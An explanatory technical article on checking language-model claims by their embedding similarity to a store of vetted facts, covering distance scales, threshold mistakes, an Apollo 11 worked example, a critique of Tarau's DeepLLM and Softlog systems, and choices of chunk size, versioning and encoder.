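# Filtering model-generated claims by their embedding distance to a store of known facts

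## What the filter tests

A language model can write a sentence that reads well but is wrong, or one that is irrelevant to the task. One quick check is to run each new sentence, called the claim, through a filter that compares it with a fact store, a collection of statements that people have already vetted. The filter turns the claim and the stored statements into lists of numbers, measures how far apart the lists are, and rejects the claim if no stored statement is close. The procedure is simple, but it is much less obvious what closeness shows about a claim. Most problems with these filters come from expecting it to show too much.

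### Text as a point

An embedding is a list of numbers produced by a model called an encoder. Batitskaia (2026), in *A map of meaning*, explains the idea with a map of web-development terms. Its two made-up axes show how much a term concerns page layout and how much it concerns page behaviour. The layout term `grid` sits at (0.9, 0.1), and code that responds to mouse clicks sits in the opposite corner. With only two axes, different terms soon land on the same spot, so real encoders use hundreds or thousands. The small model multilingual-e5-small has 384, Google's EmbeddingGemma has 768, and the two current models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* guide have 1,536 and 3,072 by default. Training sets these axes, which have no labels.

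An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one in a table. Layers of a neural network then adjust each token's vector based on the others, so "key" gets different vectors in "door key" and "API key". Pooling then reduces the token vectors to one. Multilingual-e5-small averages them, while other encoders, as Baidya (2026) explains in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, use the vector of a single summary token. Either way, a single vector represents the sentence's subject, verb and date together.

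Embedding models learn to place similar texts close together by training on matched pairs, such as a search query and an article that answers it. Training pulls the two members of a pair together and pushes unrelated texts away. According to Batitskaia, multilingual-e5-small was trained on about a billion pairs. In Batitskaia's own test, a Russian search for a way to lay out cards in even rows and columns ranked the article on `grid-template` first, although the article's title shares no word with the query.

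The training pairs therefore determine what counts as "similar". Baidya points out that an encoder trained to bring paraphrases together will not necessarily bring a question close to its correct answer. In Baidya's comparison, two paraphrase encoders, LaBSE and mMPNet, did badly at retrieval despite competitive scores on sentence similarity. For a fact filter, it also matters that the training pairs are matched because the two texts belong together, without any label for whether either is true.

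The same encoder has to embed both the store and the claims, because the axes of one encoder's embedding space don't correspond to those of another. Changing encoders therefore normally means embedding the whole store again. Some model families avoid this. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) describes encoders that extend earlier text models to images of documents while preserving the text embeddings, so existing text indexes still work.

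### Closeness and the basic rule

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Cosine distance is one minus that. In the notation of Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*:

$$\text{sim}(x,y)=\frac{\langle x,y\rangle}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},\qquad d_C(x,y)=1-\text{sim}(x,y)$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

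Write $e(c)$ for the embedding of a claim $c$, $F$ for the fact store and $\tau$ for the threshold. The basic rule is then

$$\text{accept } c \text{ if } \max_{f\in F}\ \text{sim}(e(c),e(f))\ \ge\ \tau .$$

The filter embeds the claim, finds the closest stored fact, and accepts the claim if that fact is close enough. Variants use the *k* closest facts, called the claim's nearest neighbours, instead of one. *Full Automation of Goal-driven LLM Dialog Threads* (Tarau, 2023) uses the rule to keep a chain of generated goals on topic. Guardrails AI's *Provenance Embeddings*, an off-the-shelf check for model output, applies it to each sentence to find text that the supplied sources do not support.

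The filter can find the closest fact by comparing the claim with every entry in the store. Baidya puts the practical limit of this method at a few tens of thousands of documents. Larger collections use an approximate index, which might sort the vectors into buckets beforehand and then search only the buckets nearest to the claim. Such an index occasionally misses the true nearest neighbour, which makes the claim look farther from the store than it is. The filter may then reject a good claim (a false rejection), but it will not accept a claim that an exhaustive search would have rejected, as long as the index computes its final similarities from the full vectors. Some indexes compress the vectors, which can make the similarities slightly too high or too low.

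### One threshold, several scales

Software reports closeness on several scales, and for vectors of length 1 there is an exact conversion between them. The straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two such vectors satisfies

$$\|x-y\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\langle x,y\rangle=2\,(1-\text{sim}(x,y)),$$

so the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance. Two small vectors are enough to check it by hand. Take $x=(1,0)$ and $y=(0.8,0.6)$, both of length 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.80 and their cosine distance 0.20. The difference between them is $(0.2,-0.6)$, whose squares add up to 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40, and the square root of 0.40 is 0.632. Cosine 0.80, cosine distance 0.20 and Euclidean distance 0.632 all describe the same pair.

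As Bouhsine proves, all these scales put neighbours in the same order, so the choice of scale never changes which stored fact is nearest. It does change what a threshold means. Here is the number 0.8 on four scales:

| Scale | Accept when the value is | Cosine similarity this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | at least 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance | at most 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Squared Euclidean distance | at most 0.8 | 0.60 |
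| Cosine distance | at most 0.8 | 0.20 |

This is an easy mistake to make in practice. The default threshold in the Guardrails AI check is 0.8, which looks strict to anyone used to similarities. It is a cosine distance, so the default lets through anything with a cosine similarity above 0.20. The worked example in the documentation uses 0.2 instead, with a comment that lowering the number makes the check stricter. (The parameter's description has "minimum cosine distance" where the rule needs a maximum, which cannot help.)

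The conversions also depend on the vectors having length 1. OpenAI delivers its embeddings that way, but a developer who saves space by keeping only the first 256 numbers has to rescale the shortened vector to length 1, or the formula above no longer holds. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) notes that cosine distance fails the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two vectors can be greater than the sum of their distances to a third. A claim can therefore be close to two stored facts that are not close to each other. For example, if three unit vectors lie at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, each neighbouring pair is 0.134 apart, but the outer two are 0.50 apart, well over the sum of 0.268.

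A more basic concern is that the angle between embeddings may not mean anything. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showed in 2024 that for some recommender models, stretching the item vectors along certain axes and shrinking the user vectors to match changes the cosines between items but leaves every prediction unchanged. The cosines in those models are therefore arbitrary. Bouhsine accepts the result but attributes it to how the models were trained rather than to cosine similarity itself. A model that normalises its vectors to length 1 during training cannot be rescaled this way, whereas normalising them afterwards does not fix the problem. That seems right, so a filter needs an encoder trained for cosine comparison. Vectors taken straight from a general language model are a poor substitute. Batitskaia recalls that averaged vectors from BERT, an early Google model, were worse for judging sentence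 similarity than simple word vectors from 2014.

### On topic, supported, true

The Guardrails AI documentation has a store of three sentences about the sun. The check accepts a sentence that merges two of them, one calling the sun a star and one giving the directions of sunrise and sunset. It rejects "Pluto is the farthest planet from the sun", and a comment beside that line explains that the sentence is not "false" but that the sources do not support it. (Astronomers might quarrel with "planet".) The comment points to a distinction that matters for everything a filter does, and it needs three terms:

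- A claim is on topic if it is about the subject matter that the fact store covers.
- It is supported if it follows from what the store, or some other source document, says.
- It is true if it is right about the world.

If every stored fact is true, a supported claim is also true and, for practical purposes, on topic. But many true, on-topic claims have no support in the store, because it holds only a small part of what is true about its subject.

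*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the gap between support and truth. For a reference text $R$ and a claim $c$, it uses $R\not\models c$ when the reference does not support the claim and $R\models\neg c$ when the reference contradicts it. The second condition implies the first, but many unsupported claims do not contradict the reference.

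They also had three open models answer 300 quiz questions each, and a human annotator marked the 900 answers for factual correctness. The researchers then used an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text supports, contradicts or leaves open another, to flag every answer that the short reference did not support. Among Llama-3-8B's answers, it missed one wrong answer and flagged 155 of the roughly 166 right ones. It usually flagged right answers because the model had added something true that the reference did not mention. When a language model judged support instead, cutting those additions from the answers lowered the share of correct answers wrongly flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%. A fact store has more entries than those short references, but it also leaves out true statements.

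Support can still be the right target, and Valjakka and colleagues say it often is in summarisation and in answering from retrieved documents. The mistake is to report a measure of support as a measure of truth, which is easy to do with embedding thresholds. One of the earlier benchmark studies in their survey counted an answer as correct when its cosine similarity to the reference exceeded 0.9.

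Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, labels each claim's source and correctness separately. The models in that study answered questions about a city neighbourhood from a short brief of map data. One label records whether a claim came from the brief or from the model's training, and the other records whether it was correct. With only the second label, a model that ignored the brief and happened to be right would look the same as one that had used it.

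Unsupported claims also differ in kind. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sentences that contradict their source from two other kinds. "Fabricated" sentences have no backing in the source or in outside knowledge. "Out-Dependent" sentences follow from the source plus outside knowledge, but not from the source alone. In the paper's example of an Out-Dependent sentence, a summary credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six Masters wins, where the article mentions only green jackets. A reader has to know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. About 9% of the model-written summary sentences in the paper's data were Out-Dependent.

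### Four claims about Apollo 11

A very small store shows how the three properties come apart. Suppose it holds these facts:

1. Apollo 11 lifted off on July 16, 1969.
2. The Apollo 11 lunar module, Eagle, landed on the Moon on July 20, 1969.
3. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon during Apollo 11.
4. Michael Collins flew the Apollo 11 command module, Columbia.

Four claims arrive. The similarities in the last column are illustrative; no encoder produced them.

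| Claim | On topic | Supported | True | Cosine to nearest fact (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle touched down on the Moon on July 20, 1969. | yes | yes | yes | 0.93 |
| Eagle touched down on the Moon on July 20, 1968. | yes | no, contradicted | no | 0.91 |
| Grumman built the lunar module Eagle. | yes | no, absent | yes | 0.66 |
| Yeast makes bread dough rise. | no | no, absent | yes | 0.05 |

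Under Ding and colleagues' definitions, the Grumman sentence and the yeast sentence are both Out-Dependent, meaning that they are true but the store does not establish them. They differ only in topic, which embedding distance should be good at detecting.

At a threshold of 0.80, the filter accepts both date claims and rejects the Grumman and yeast claims. Whether that is a good result depends on what the filter is for.

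If the filter's job is to keep a model on the subject of Apollo 11, it should pass the first three claims and reject the one about yeast. Any threshold between 0.05 and 0.66 does this, so the threshold doesn't need to be precise. The threshold of 0.80 was too strict for this purpose and wrongly rejected the Grumman sentence.

A filter meant to pass only supported claims should accept only the 1969 sentence. That requires a threshold between 0.91 and 0.93, and there is little reason to expect a real encoder to leave even that small a gap between the true and false claims. Related texts with opposite sentiments typically have cosine similarities within a band 0.05 to 0.10 wide, according to *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), and a claim that copied the stored wording but changed the year could well score above a true claim worded more loosely. The filter is likely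 to pass the 1968 sentence when it should reject it, an error called a false acceptance.

To pass only true claims, the filter would have to accept the claims at 0.93, 0.66 and 0.05 and reject the one at 0.91. No single threshold can do that, because 0.91 falls between 0.66 and 0.93.

Adding facts to the store fixes only some of these errors. If the store gains the fact that Grumman built Eagle, the Grumman claim has support and its similarity rises. More facts would not help the filter catch the false 1968 claim, because the store already holds the correct date and the claim is very similar to the sentence that states it.

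## The filter in Tarau's automated reasoning system

Paul Tarau, a computer scientist at the University of North Texas, built the accept-if-close rule into a larger program in 2023 and released it as DeepLLM. The program repeatedly prompts a language model about one topic, turns the replies into logical rules, and derives conclusions from them. The filter determines which replies count as facts, so its errors carry over into the conclusions.

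### From one phrase to a set of rules

The user supplies a short phrase as the starting goal. In an OR-step, the program prompts the model for two or three alternative ways to make progress on a goal. In an AND-step, it prompts the model for a few subgoals that together make up one of those alternatives. Each prompt lists the goals already expanded on the current path, because the model keeps no memory between calls and its answers would otherwise drift off topic. The program alternates between the two steps, repeating them on every subgoal down to a depth that the user sets.

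Tarau records the model's replies as Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "*h* holds if *b₁*, *b₂* and the rest all hold". He borrows his notation from Prolog, a logic-programming language, which writes such a rule as `h :- b1, b2, ..., bn`. In his smallest example, the starting goal is "Logic Programming" and the depth is 1. The model offers three alternatives, "Symbolic reasoning", "Rule-based systems" and "Predicate calculus", and gives each five subgoals. Those under "Symbolic reasoning" include "Semantic networks" and "Automated theorem proving".

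At the depth limit, 15 subgoals remain unexpanded. Tarau treats them as abducibles, the logic-programming term for hypotheses that a reasoner may assume unless something rules them out. This run has no filter, so the program assumes all 15. It then computes the minimal model, the smallest set of statements that the facts and rules force to be true. The program starts from the facts, adds the conclusion of any rule whose conditions are all in the set, and repeats until nothing changes. Loops in the rules don't disrupt this process, which is useful because language models often repeat earlier ideas. The resulting model has 19 entries: the 15 subgoals, the three alternatives and the starting goal.

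### What a rejection removes

When the filter is on, the program compares every goal that reaches the depth limit with the facts in the store. If a stored fact is close enough, the program writes a new rule with the goal as its head and that fact as its body. Because the stored fact holds, the goal holds too, and the rule also records why the program accepted it. If no stored fact is close enough, the program writes `goal :- fail`, which can never add the goal to the model because `fail` never holds.

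Rejecting a subgoal can also remove goals further up. Suppose the filter had rejected "Semantic networks" in the example above. "Symbolic reasoning" needs all five of its subgoals, so it would be removed too, and the model would shrink from 19 entries to 17. Its other four subgoals would stay because each is a fact in its own right. The starting goal, "Logic Programming", would also stay because the other two alternatives still support it. It would be removed only if every alternative lost at least one subgoal, which could happen with as few as three rejections out of 15.

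Tarau expects the OR-steps to leave plenty of choices after a failure, but this depends on how often the filter rejects good subgoals. If it wrongly rejected 10% of them, independently of one another, an alternative with five good subgoals would survive with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. At least one of three such alternatives would survive with probability 1 − 0.41³ ≈ 0.93. At a false rejection rate of 20%, the two figures fall to 0.33 and 0.70. These figures are only a rough guide because real errors are unlikely to be independent, but they show how quickly a modest error rate builds up when rules need every subgoal.

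A rejected goal can still end up in the model, because `goal :- fail` does not make the goal false, and another rule with the same head may succeed. This may have happened in Tarau's film-recommendation run, which starts from *The Godfather* and uses a language model as the judge instead of embeddings. The abridged trace contains three rejections of *Reservoir Dogs*, yet the film is among the 11 entries in the final model. Tarau doesn't explain this, but a second rule for the film would, as would an approval in the omitted part of the trace.

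The embedding check also doesn't test the rules. The program relies on the language model's judgment that those five subgoals add up to "Symbolic reasoning". A reader called Stassa raised a related objection in *Prolog in the age of generative AI*, a thread on a Prolog forum. Resolution, the inference method that Tarau adapts, is provably sound, and Stassa could not see where the new system provided any such guarantee. Tarau replied that the basic step is the same, except that Prolog fetches a rule from a database, while his program has the language model write one. That seems a fair description of the system, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the deductions are sound given the rules, but the quality of the rules depends on the model that wrote them.

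### One neighbour or several

In the simplest version of the filter, the code fetches the single nearest stored fact, reads off a score called `rate`, and accepts the goal if `rate > threshold`. Tarau's text also describes a version with *k* neighbours, which accepts a goal when their average distance from it, possibly weighted, is *below* a threshold. The two inequalities point in opposite directions, but both are right if `rate` is a similarity. Write $s_i$ for the cosine similarity to neighbour $i$, and let the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Then

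$$\sum_i w_i(1-s_i)<1-\tau\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\sum_i w_i s_i>\tau .$$

Tarau's vector store can return either Euclidean distances or what he calls "normalized dot-product distances". The second name is confusing because these values are cosine similarities, which rise as texts get closer. If someone switched the store to Euclidean distance without changing the rest of the code, the filter would accept distant goals and reject near ones.

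Averaging makes the filter stricter about goals that are close to only one fact. If a goal has similarities of 0.93, 0.55 and 0.50 to its three nearest facts, the average is 0.66, and a threshold of 0.80 rejects it. That may be reasonable for checking whether a goal is on topic, since an on-topic goal should have several facts near it, but it makes less sense for checking whether a goal is supported, since one fact can be enough. Giving the nearest fact more weight reduces the problem.

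With several neighbours, unlike with one, the choice of scale can also change which goal ranks higher. Suppose one goal has similarities of 0.98 and 0.40 to its two neighbours, and another has 0.70 to both. The second has the higher average similarity, 0.70 against 0.69. But the first is closer in Euclidean distance, at an average of 0.65 against 0.77, because the square root in the conversion gives extra weight to a single very near neighbour.

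### Scores from one run

One run in Tarau's appendix starts from "Expansion of the universe" and takes its stored facts from the Wikipedia article on the subject. It gives these scores:

| Goal | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating universe | 0.7293 | accepted |
| Dark energy | 0.593 | accepted |
| Quantum fields | 0.5799 | accepted |
| Vacuum energy | 0.5524 | accepted |
| Energy density | 0.3581 | rejected |
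| Zero-point energy | 0.3579 | rejected |

(Tarau labels the scorer a "Rater oracle", his name for a language model that gives marks out of 100. The four-decimal scores and the Wikipedia facts suggest embedding similarities instead.)

The two rejections are hard to defend on the physics. Vacuum energy passed, and the zero-point energy of quantum fields is a standard explanation of it. Energy density appears in the equations that govern the expansion. The threshold for this run must be between 0.3581 and 0.5524, but Tarau does not give it. Another run in the appendix, on artificial general intelligence, uses 0.35, which would have let both rejected goals pass. *deepllm*, the documentation for the released code, uses 0.5 for a run on the same topic. Tarau doesn't explain either number.

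Tarau points out in *Prolog in the age of generative AI* that most of the goals are noun phrases rather than statements, because that is what the prompts ask for, typically in two to four words. "Vacuum energy" asserts nothing, so it can't be true or false, and the filter can establish at most that the phrase belongs to the subject. His paper introduces the one-neighbour check to tell whether a goal is "on topic". But the accepted goal then becomes the head of a logical rule with a true sentence as its body, and the result misleadingly looks like a proof.

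A few runs use longer text, such as step-by-step instructions for repairing a flat tyre, and Tarau suggests using full sentences as a future extension. Full sentences would suit the logic better, but they would also expose the filter to claims that are on topic but false, like the wrong landing date in the Apollo 11 example.

### Proposals for extending the filter

Tarau suggests that the threshold could adjust during a run, or that a program could learn it from past decisions, but gives no procedure for either. Learning from past decisions requires someone to mark which ones were right, because the record includes the filter's own mistakes.

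Tarau also proposes checking goals at every step instead of only at the depth limit. Rejecting a goal early would avoid expanding everything below it. The tree grows fast, since 15 subgoals at depth 1 become 225 at depth 2 if each expands into 15 more.

Where no fact store exists, a language model can judge goals instead, either by answering true or false or by giving a score. The true-or-false prompt asks whether a goal is *relevant* to the starting topic, so this check also tests topic. Using a model is much slower than comparing embeddings. Tarau puts each model reply at roughly half a second to three seconds, so judging 225 goals one after another would add about two to eleven minutes.

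Another proposal is to treat similarities as probabilities and attach them to the rules, for use in a probabilistic logic language such as ProbLog. However, a cosine similarity of 0.6 does not necessarily correspond to a 60% probability, and combining such values through the rules would compound the error. For example, five independent subgoals at 0.6, about the score of "Dark energy" above, would give their parent a probability of 0.08.

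Tarau also suggests storing negative facts, which are examples of what the filter should keep out. A model that explains how to repair something often recommends calling the manufacturer, which doesn't help someone who wants the steps. The program could store such advice and prefer goals whose average distance from it is large. But an average can hide a close match. If a goal matches one of ten negative facts exactly and has a similarity of 0.1 to the other nine, its average cosine distance is still 0.81. The filter would catch this goal if it used the distance to the nearest negative fact, which is 0.

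Negative facts could also help distinguish a subject from a closely related one. A filter for Apollo 11 might store facts about Apollo 12 as negative facts, since texts about the two missions share most of their vocabulary.

Tarau (2024), in *Through the Looking Glass, and what Horn Clause Programs Found There*, develops the logic for this. The system there pairs a program that proves statements with one that refutes them. In the refuting half, each rule leads from a statement to its possible consequences, and the statement falls if all of those are false. As future work, Tarau proposes that cosine similarity to positive and negative facts could decide which half adopts an unresolved goal. He gives no formula. The simplest version, with $F^+$ and $F^-$ for the two stores, would adopt a goal $g$ as true if

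$$\max_{f\in F^+}\text{sim}(e(g),e(f))\;>\;\max_{f\in F^-}\text{sim}(e(g),e(f)).$$

This comparison needs no absolute threshold, but it assigns a goal to one side even when the goal is far from both. Requiring a minimum similarity would fix this by leaving such goals undecided, which matches the paper's category of things the system can neither prove nor disprove.

One objection is that the number of false claims is unlimited. Tarau answers that real decisions start from a small set of positive and negative facts. This is plausible for the border between two subjects, but much less so for wrong dates. A list of wrong dates would never be complete, and every entry would also be close to the true claim. In some of the 2024 examples, "false" also means *unwanted*. One generated program, about the use of tactical nuclear weapons, lists "Severe food shortages" as a negative fact because nobody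 wants them, but a claim close to that entry could well be true.

### The evidence for "hallucination-free" answers

Tarau's 2023 paper describes the system's answers as "hallucination-free" (the quotation marks are in the paper) and as more accurate than those from a long session with a search engine or chatbot. It reports no error rates, and its appendix contains only example runs, the rules they generated and a prompt. Nobody labelled the accepted and rejected goals as right or wrong, so the rates of false acceptance and false rejection are unknown. The paper also doesn't compare the system with the same language model running unfiltered.

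In his announcement of the software, *DeepLLM, a tool that automates focusing GPT-4's reasoning*, Tarau drops the quotation marks and promises exploration "truthfully and hallucination free". One reader of the announcement found the work intriguing but noted the lack of quantifiable metrics, and suggested comparing it with plain GPT-4 on 30 to 50 test cases. Tarau replied that he planned to include metrics in the next version of the paper. On the Prolog forum, Stassa also thought that a few examples in an appendix would not be enough.

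This evidence does not support the description. The examples do show that the program stays on topic, which is useful and is also what an embedding filter should be best at.

Tarau describes several limits of the method. Similarity doesn't work for recommending films, books or songs, he writes, because the ordinary meanings of the words in a title dominate its embedding. An encoder may well place *Fight Club* near boxing gyms, for example. His *Godfather* run relies on a model judge instead. Strict integrity constraints, rules that forbid certain goals from holding together, often leave a contradictory program with an empty model, so he lets developers settle for a partial one. At greater depths, small changes to the wording of a prompt can drastically change the final model. This sensitivity would also make error rates harder to measure, since the results of one run on a topic would be a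 poor guide to the next.

### Softlog

*On LLM-generated Logic Programs and their Inference Execution Methods* (Tarau, 2025) applies the same idea to database queries. Softlog, an extension of Tarau's Prolog-like language Natlog, accepts stored sentences that are close to the query, whereas ordinary Prolog requires an exact match, apart from variables. A query contains the text, the number of neighbours *k*, a threshold and a variable to hold the answer. The code divides the threshold by 100, fetches the *k* nearest sentences, and returns those whose distance is at most the scaled threshold. Tarau sets *k* to 3 and the threshold to 70, so the code fetches three neighbours and keeps those within 0.70.

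The threshold is now a maximum distance, so raising it makes Softlog more permissive. In the DeepLLM app, raising the threshold makes the filter stricter. (A comment in the Softlog code calls the number a "minimum" distance, the same slip as in the Guardrails AI documentation.)

Tarau tests Softlog on a small file of quotations. The query "What happens if you do not know where you go" returns two sentences about not knowing where you are going. The one credited to Yogi Berra is at distance 0.587 and the one credited to Lewis Carroll at 0.672. The third neighbour presumably lay beyond 0.70. Tarau doesn't specify the type of distance, which makes a large difference to how strict the setting is. For vectors of length 1, the cosine similarities would be:

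| If the distance is | Berra, 0.587 | Carroll, 0.672 | Threshold, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Squared Euclidean | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Euclidean | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Two more queries show how loose a match can be. When asked what Wilde said about temptation, Softlog finds Oscar Wilde's line even though the query gives only his surname. When asked what Alice said about following advice, it finds a sentence credited to Lewis Carroll that doesn't mention Alice. These three queries are the only evidence Tarau gives for Softlog's accuracy.

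Returning a stored sentence is safer than letting a generated one through. If Softlog makes a bad match, the user sees a stored sentence that doesn't answer the question, and can usually tell. But Softlog also saves each match as a rule, with the query as head and the stored sentence as body. A developer can add these rules to an ordinary logic program, which then gives the same answers without embeddings. The program treats a match at 0.672 the same as an exact one, unless the developer keeps the distances.

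The filter's reliability also depends on the accuracy of the stored sentences. The Carroll quotation, that any road will get you there, is a well-known misattribution. It paraphrases Alice's conversation with the Cheshire Cat and does not appear in the book, but Softlog returns it still attributed to Carroll. Tarau notes that the method works well when a query is "close enough" to a stored sentence, and thinks this is a reasonable assumption when the facts come from several runs of a language model as well as from reference material. Adding sentences does make a near match more likely, but if a model wrote some of them and nobody checked them, a near match may only mean that the model has repeated itself.

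*Modeling Next-Token Prediction as Left-Nested Intuitionistic Implication* (Tarau, 2026), a more recent paper, includes a retrieval method that doesn't use embeddings. The method finds a stored sentence only if the sentence contains the query's words in the same unbroken order. Tarau lists paraphrases and misspellings among the things it can't handle. On the Apollo 11 store, exact matching would reject the claim that Eagle touched down in 1968, but it would also reject the same claim with the correct year, because the stored fact uses "landed" instead of "touched down".

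## Preparing the store and scoring a claim against it

The wording of the stored sentences, the type of distance and the number of neighbours, as well as the language model, all affected which goals passed Tarau's filter. Anyone building a filter has to make these choices before scoring the first claim. Mistakes are usually hard to notice because the program still runs but rejects good claims or accepts bad ones.

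### What the store has to cover

A gap in the store causes false rejections, as happened to the sentence about Grumman building Eagle. Adding facts can fill the gap, but it also affects other claims. Each claim is scored by its similarity to the closest fact, so new facts can raise its score but never lower it. If the threshold stays the same, the larger store accepts every claim that the smaller one accepted, and usually some more. Those extra claims will mostly be on topic if the new facts are, but facts added by mistake from another subject can let in off-topic claims. It therefore helps to write down the boundary of the subject before adding facts, for example by deciding whether a store about Apollo 11 should include the astronauts' later careers.

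Broestl, Struever and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems*, measure coverage for a related job, which is checking whether a set of test questions reaches every part of a document collection. They find each document segment's distance to the nearest question, average these distances and subtract the result from 1. For a fact store, the useful version runs the other way. Take a sample $G$ of good claims, of the kind the model is expected to produce, and compute

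$$C(G,F)=1-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{c\in G}\ \min_{f\in F}\ d_C(e(c),e(f)).$$

This is the average similarity between a good claim and its closest fact. An overall average can hide a gap in the store, so it is better to compute it separately for each part of the subject. Broestl and colleagues do this by sorting the document segments into clusters. In one trial, they mixed the prospectus of an S&P 500 index fund with a document about bird species and used five questions about the fund. The two fund clusters scored 86.5% and 87.4%, and the bird cluster scored 43.2%. The measure can therefore reveal irrelevant documents as well as gaps, at least when a document is as unrelated as this one. Even the text about birds had an average similarity of 0.43 to the nearest question about the fund, so a threshold that seems moderate may let in completely unrelated text.

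### How much text makes one fact

A stored unit could be a single fact, a sentence or a whole paragraph. Long units have a problem that a little arithmetic makes clear. Suppose that an encoder averages its token vectors and that a paragraph has $m$ sentences of equal length. Suppose also that each sentence's vector has length 1 and that any two of them have cosine similarity $\rho$. The similarity between the paragraph and one of its own sentences is then

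$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}}.$$

The formula gives 0.50 for four unrelated sentences ($\rho=0$) and 0.79 for four related ones ($\rho=0.5$). In both cases, a claim that copied a stored sentence word for word would miss a threshold of 0.80. Real encoders don't follow the formula exactly, because each token's vector also depends on the tokens around it. But *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) also attributes the problem with long texts to pooling, and finds that changes of subject within a text matter more than its length. In the formula, a text that keeps changing subject has a low $\rho$.

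Very short units have too little context. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) tested six encoders, and all of them lost accuracy when the text was in extremely short fragments. At 32 tokens they had recovered at least 95% of their best score. (The passages in that test averaged only about 60 tokens, so it says little about long units.)

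The evidence on single-fact units is mixed. According to *Data Overdose?*, a 2025 paper on building knowledge graphs, Chen and colleagues had better retrieval with single propositions than with sentences or paragraphs on every dataset they tried. But in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) got better results with paragraphs. They tested four encoders on six document collections, using a score that rewards placing the right documents near the top of the first ten results. Going by the averages in their results table, propositions scored 18% to 22% below paragraphs.

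SciFact, where each query is a single scientific claim, is the closest of the six collections to what a fact filter does. Propositions lost at most 6% there, and with one encoder they did slightly better than paragraphs. The losses were much larger on ArguAna, at 23% to 49%, where each query is an entire argument and a proposition is a small fragment by comparison.

Other studies mostly agree that the best size depends on the query:

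- *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) found almost no overall difference between sizes from 64 to 2,048 tokens. But fact-heavy, exam-style questions did best at 128 tokens and steadily worse above that, while scientific queries kept improving up to 2,048.
- In chemistry, by contrast, *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025) found that 128-token units did worst.
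- *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval* (2025) reports a case where recall fell by 10–15% at 512 tokens, yet 512 was the best size for questions about news articles.

The task in these studies was to find passages that answer a question, whereas a filter compares one statement with another. For a filter, the safest choice seems to be storing units about as long as a claim, each naming its subject in full.

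Zhou and colleagues also tested a way to give short units some context, which was to encode the whole document first and then average the token vectors in each unit. This raised the scores of propositions by 16% to 27% on average. But it made the right passage within a single book harder to find, probably because it makes units from the same document more alike. A filter that checks for support could have the same problem. Replacing "it" with "the Apollo 11 lunar module, Eagle" adds context without blending in the rest of the document.

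A language model can do the splitting, but someone should check the results. According to *Data Overdose?* (2025), Chen and colleagues examined 408 propositions that GPT-4 had extracted and found that 0.7% were unfaithful to the text, 2.9% could have been split further and 4.9% did not make sense alone. An unfaithful rate of 0.7% would put about 70 false entries in a store of 10,000 facts, and each would let false claims through the filter until someone removed it.

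### Dates and versions

Some facts stop being true. "Michael Collins and Buzz Aldrin are the surviving members of the Apollo 11 crew" was true until Collins died in April 2021. If the store still holds that sentence, an outdated claim will match it almost perfectly. Each entry therefore needs a source, the date it was vetted, and the period when it is true, so that the filter can leave outdated facts out of the search.

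Even if the store replaces the expired sentence with one that reports Collins's death, the outdated claim may still lie close to the new sentence, just as the 1968 landing date lay close to the 1969 one. The dates stored with the facts are more useful to a person or program that then reads the matched fact.

Marking a fact as expired is better than deleting it, because anyone investigating an old verdict needs the store as it stood at the time. For the same reason, the log should record which versions of the store, the encoder and the splitting rules produced each verdict. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a document-processing system that uses byte-for-byte identical embedding models for stored text and test queries. If a provider updated a hosted encoder without notice, this match would break, and the filter would then compare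 vectors from two different spaces.

### Choosing an encoder

Encoders differ greatly in how similar they make unrelated texts. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, embedded Reddit comments with three of them and averaged the cosine similarity of random pairs:

| Encoder | Trained for sentence similarity | Mean similarity of random pairs |
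|---|---|---|
| mpnet (all-mpnet-base-v2) | yes | 0.111 |
| BGE (BGE-base-en-v1.5) | yes | 0.520 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, averaged tokens | no | 0.924 |

A threshold of 0.65 would be strict with mpnet, less strict with BGE, and nearly useless with DeBERTa. A threshold copied from another project is therefore meaningful only with the same encoder.

A larger encoder is not necessarily better at matching claims. *Claim2Vec* (Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) compared 14 multilingual encoders on three collections of claims from fact-checkers. The task was to group claims that a single fact-check could settle, scored by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. An encoder with 278 million parameters beat one with 9 billion on all three collections, by 0.837 to 0.608, 0.701 to 0.418 and 0.540 to 0.479. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking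 Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) found that larger encoders retrieve passages better, although badly split text still worsened their results. Both findings can be right because retrieving passages and matching claims are different tasks.

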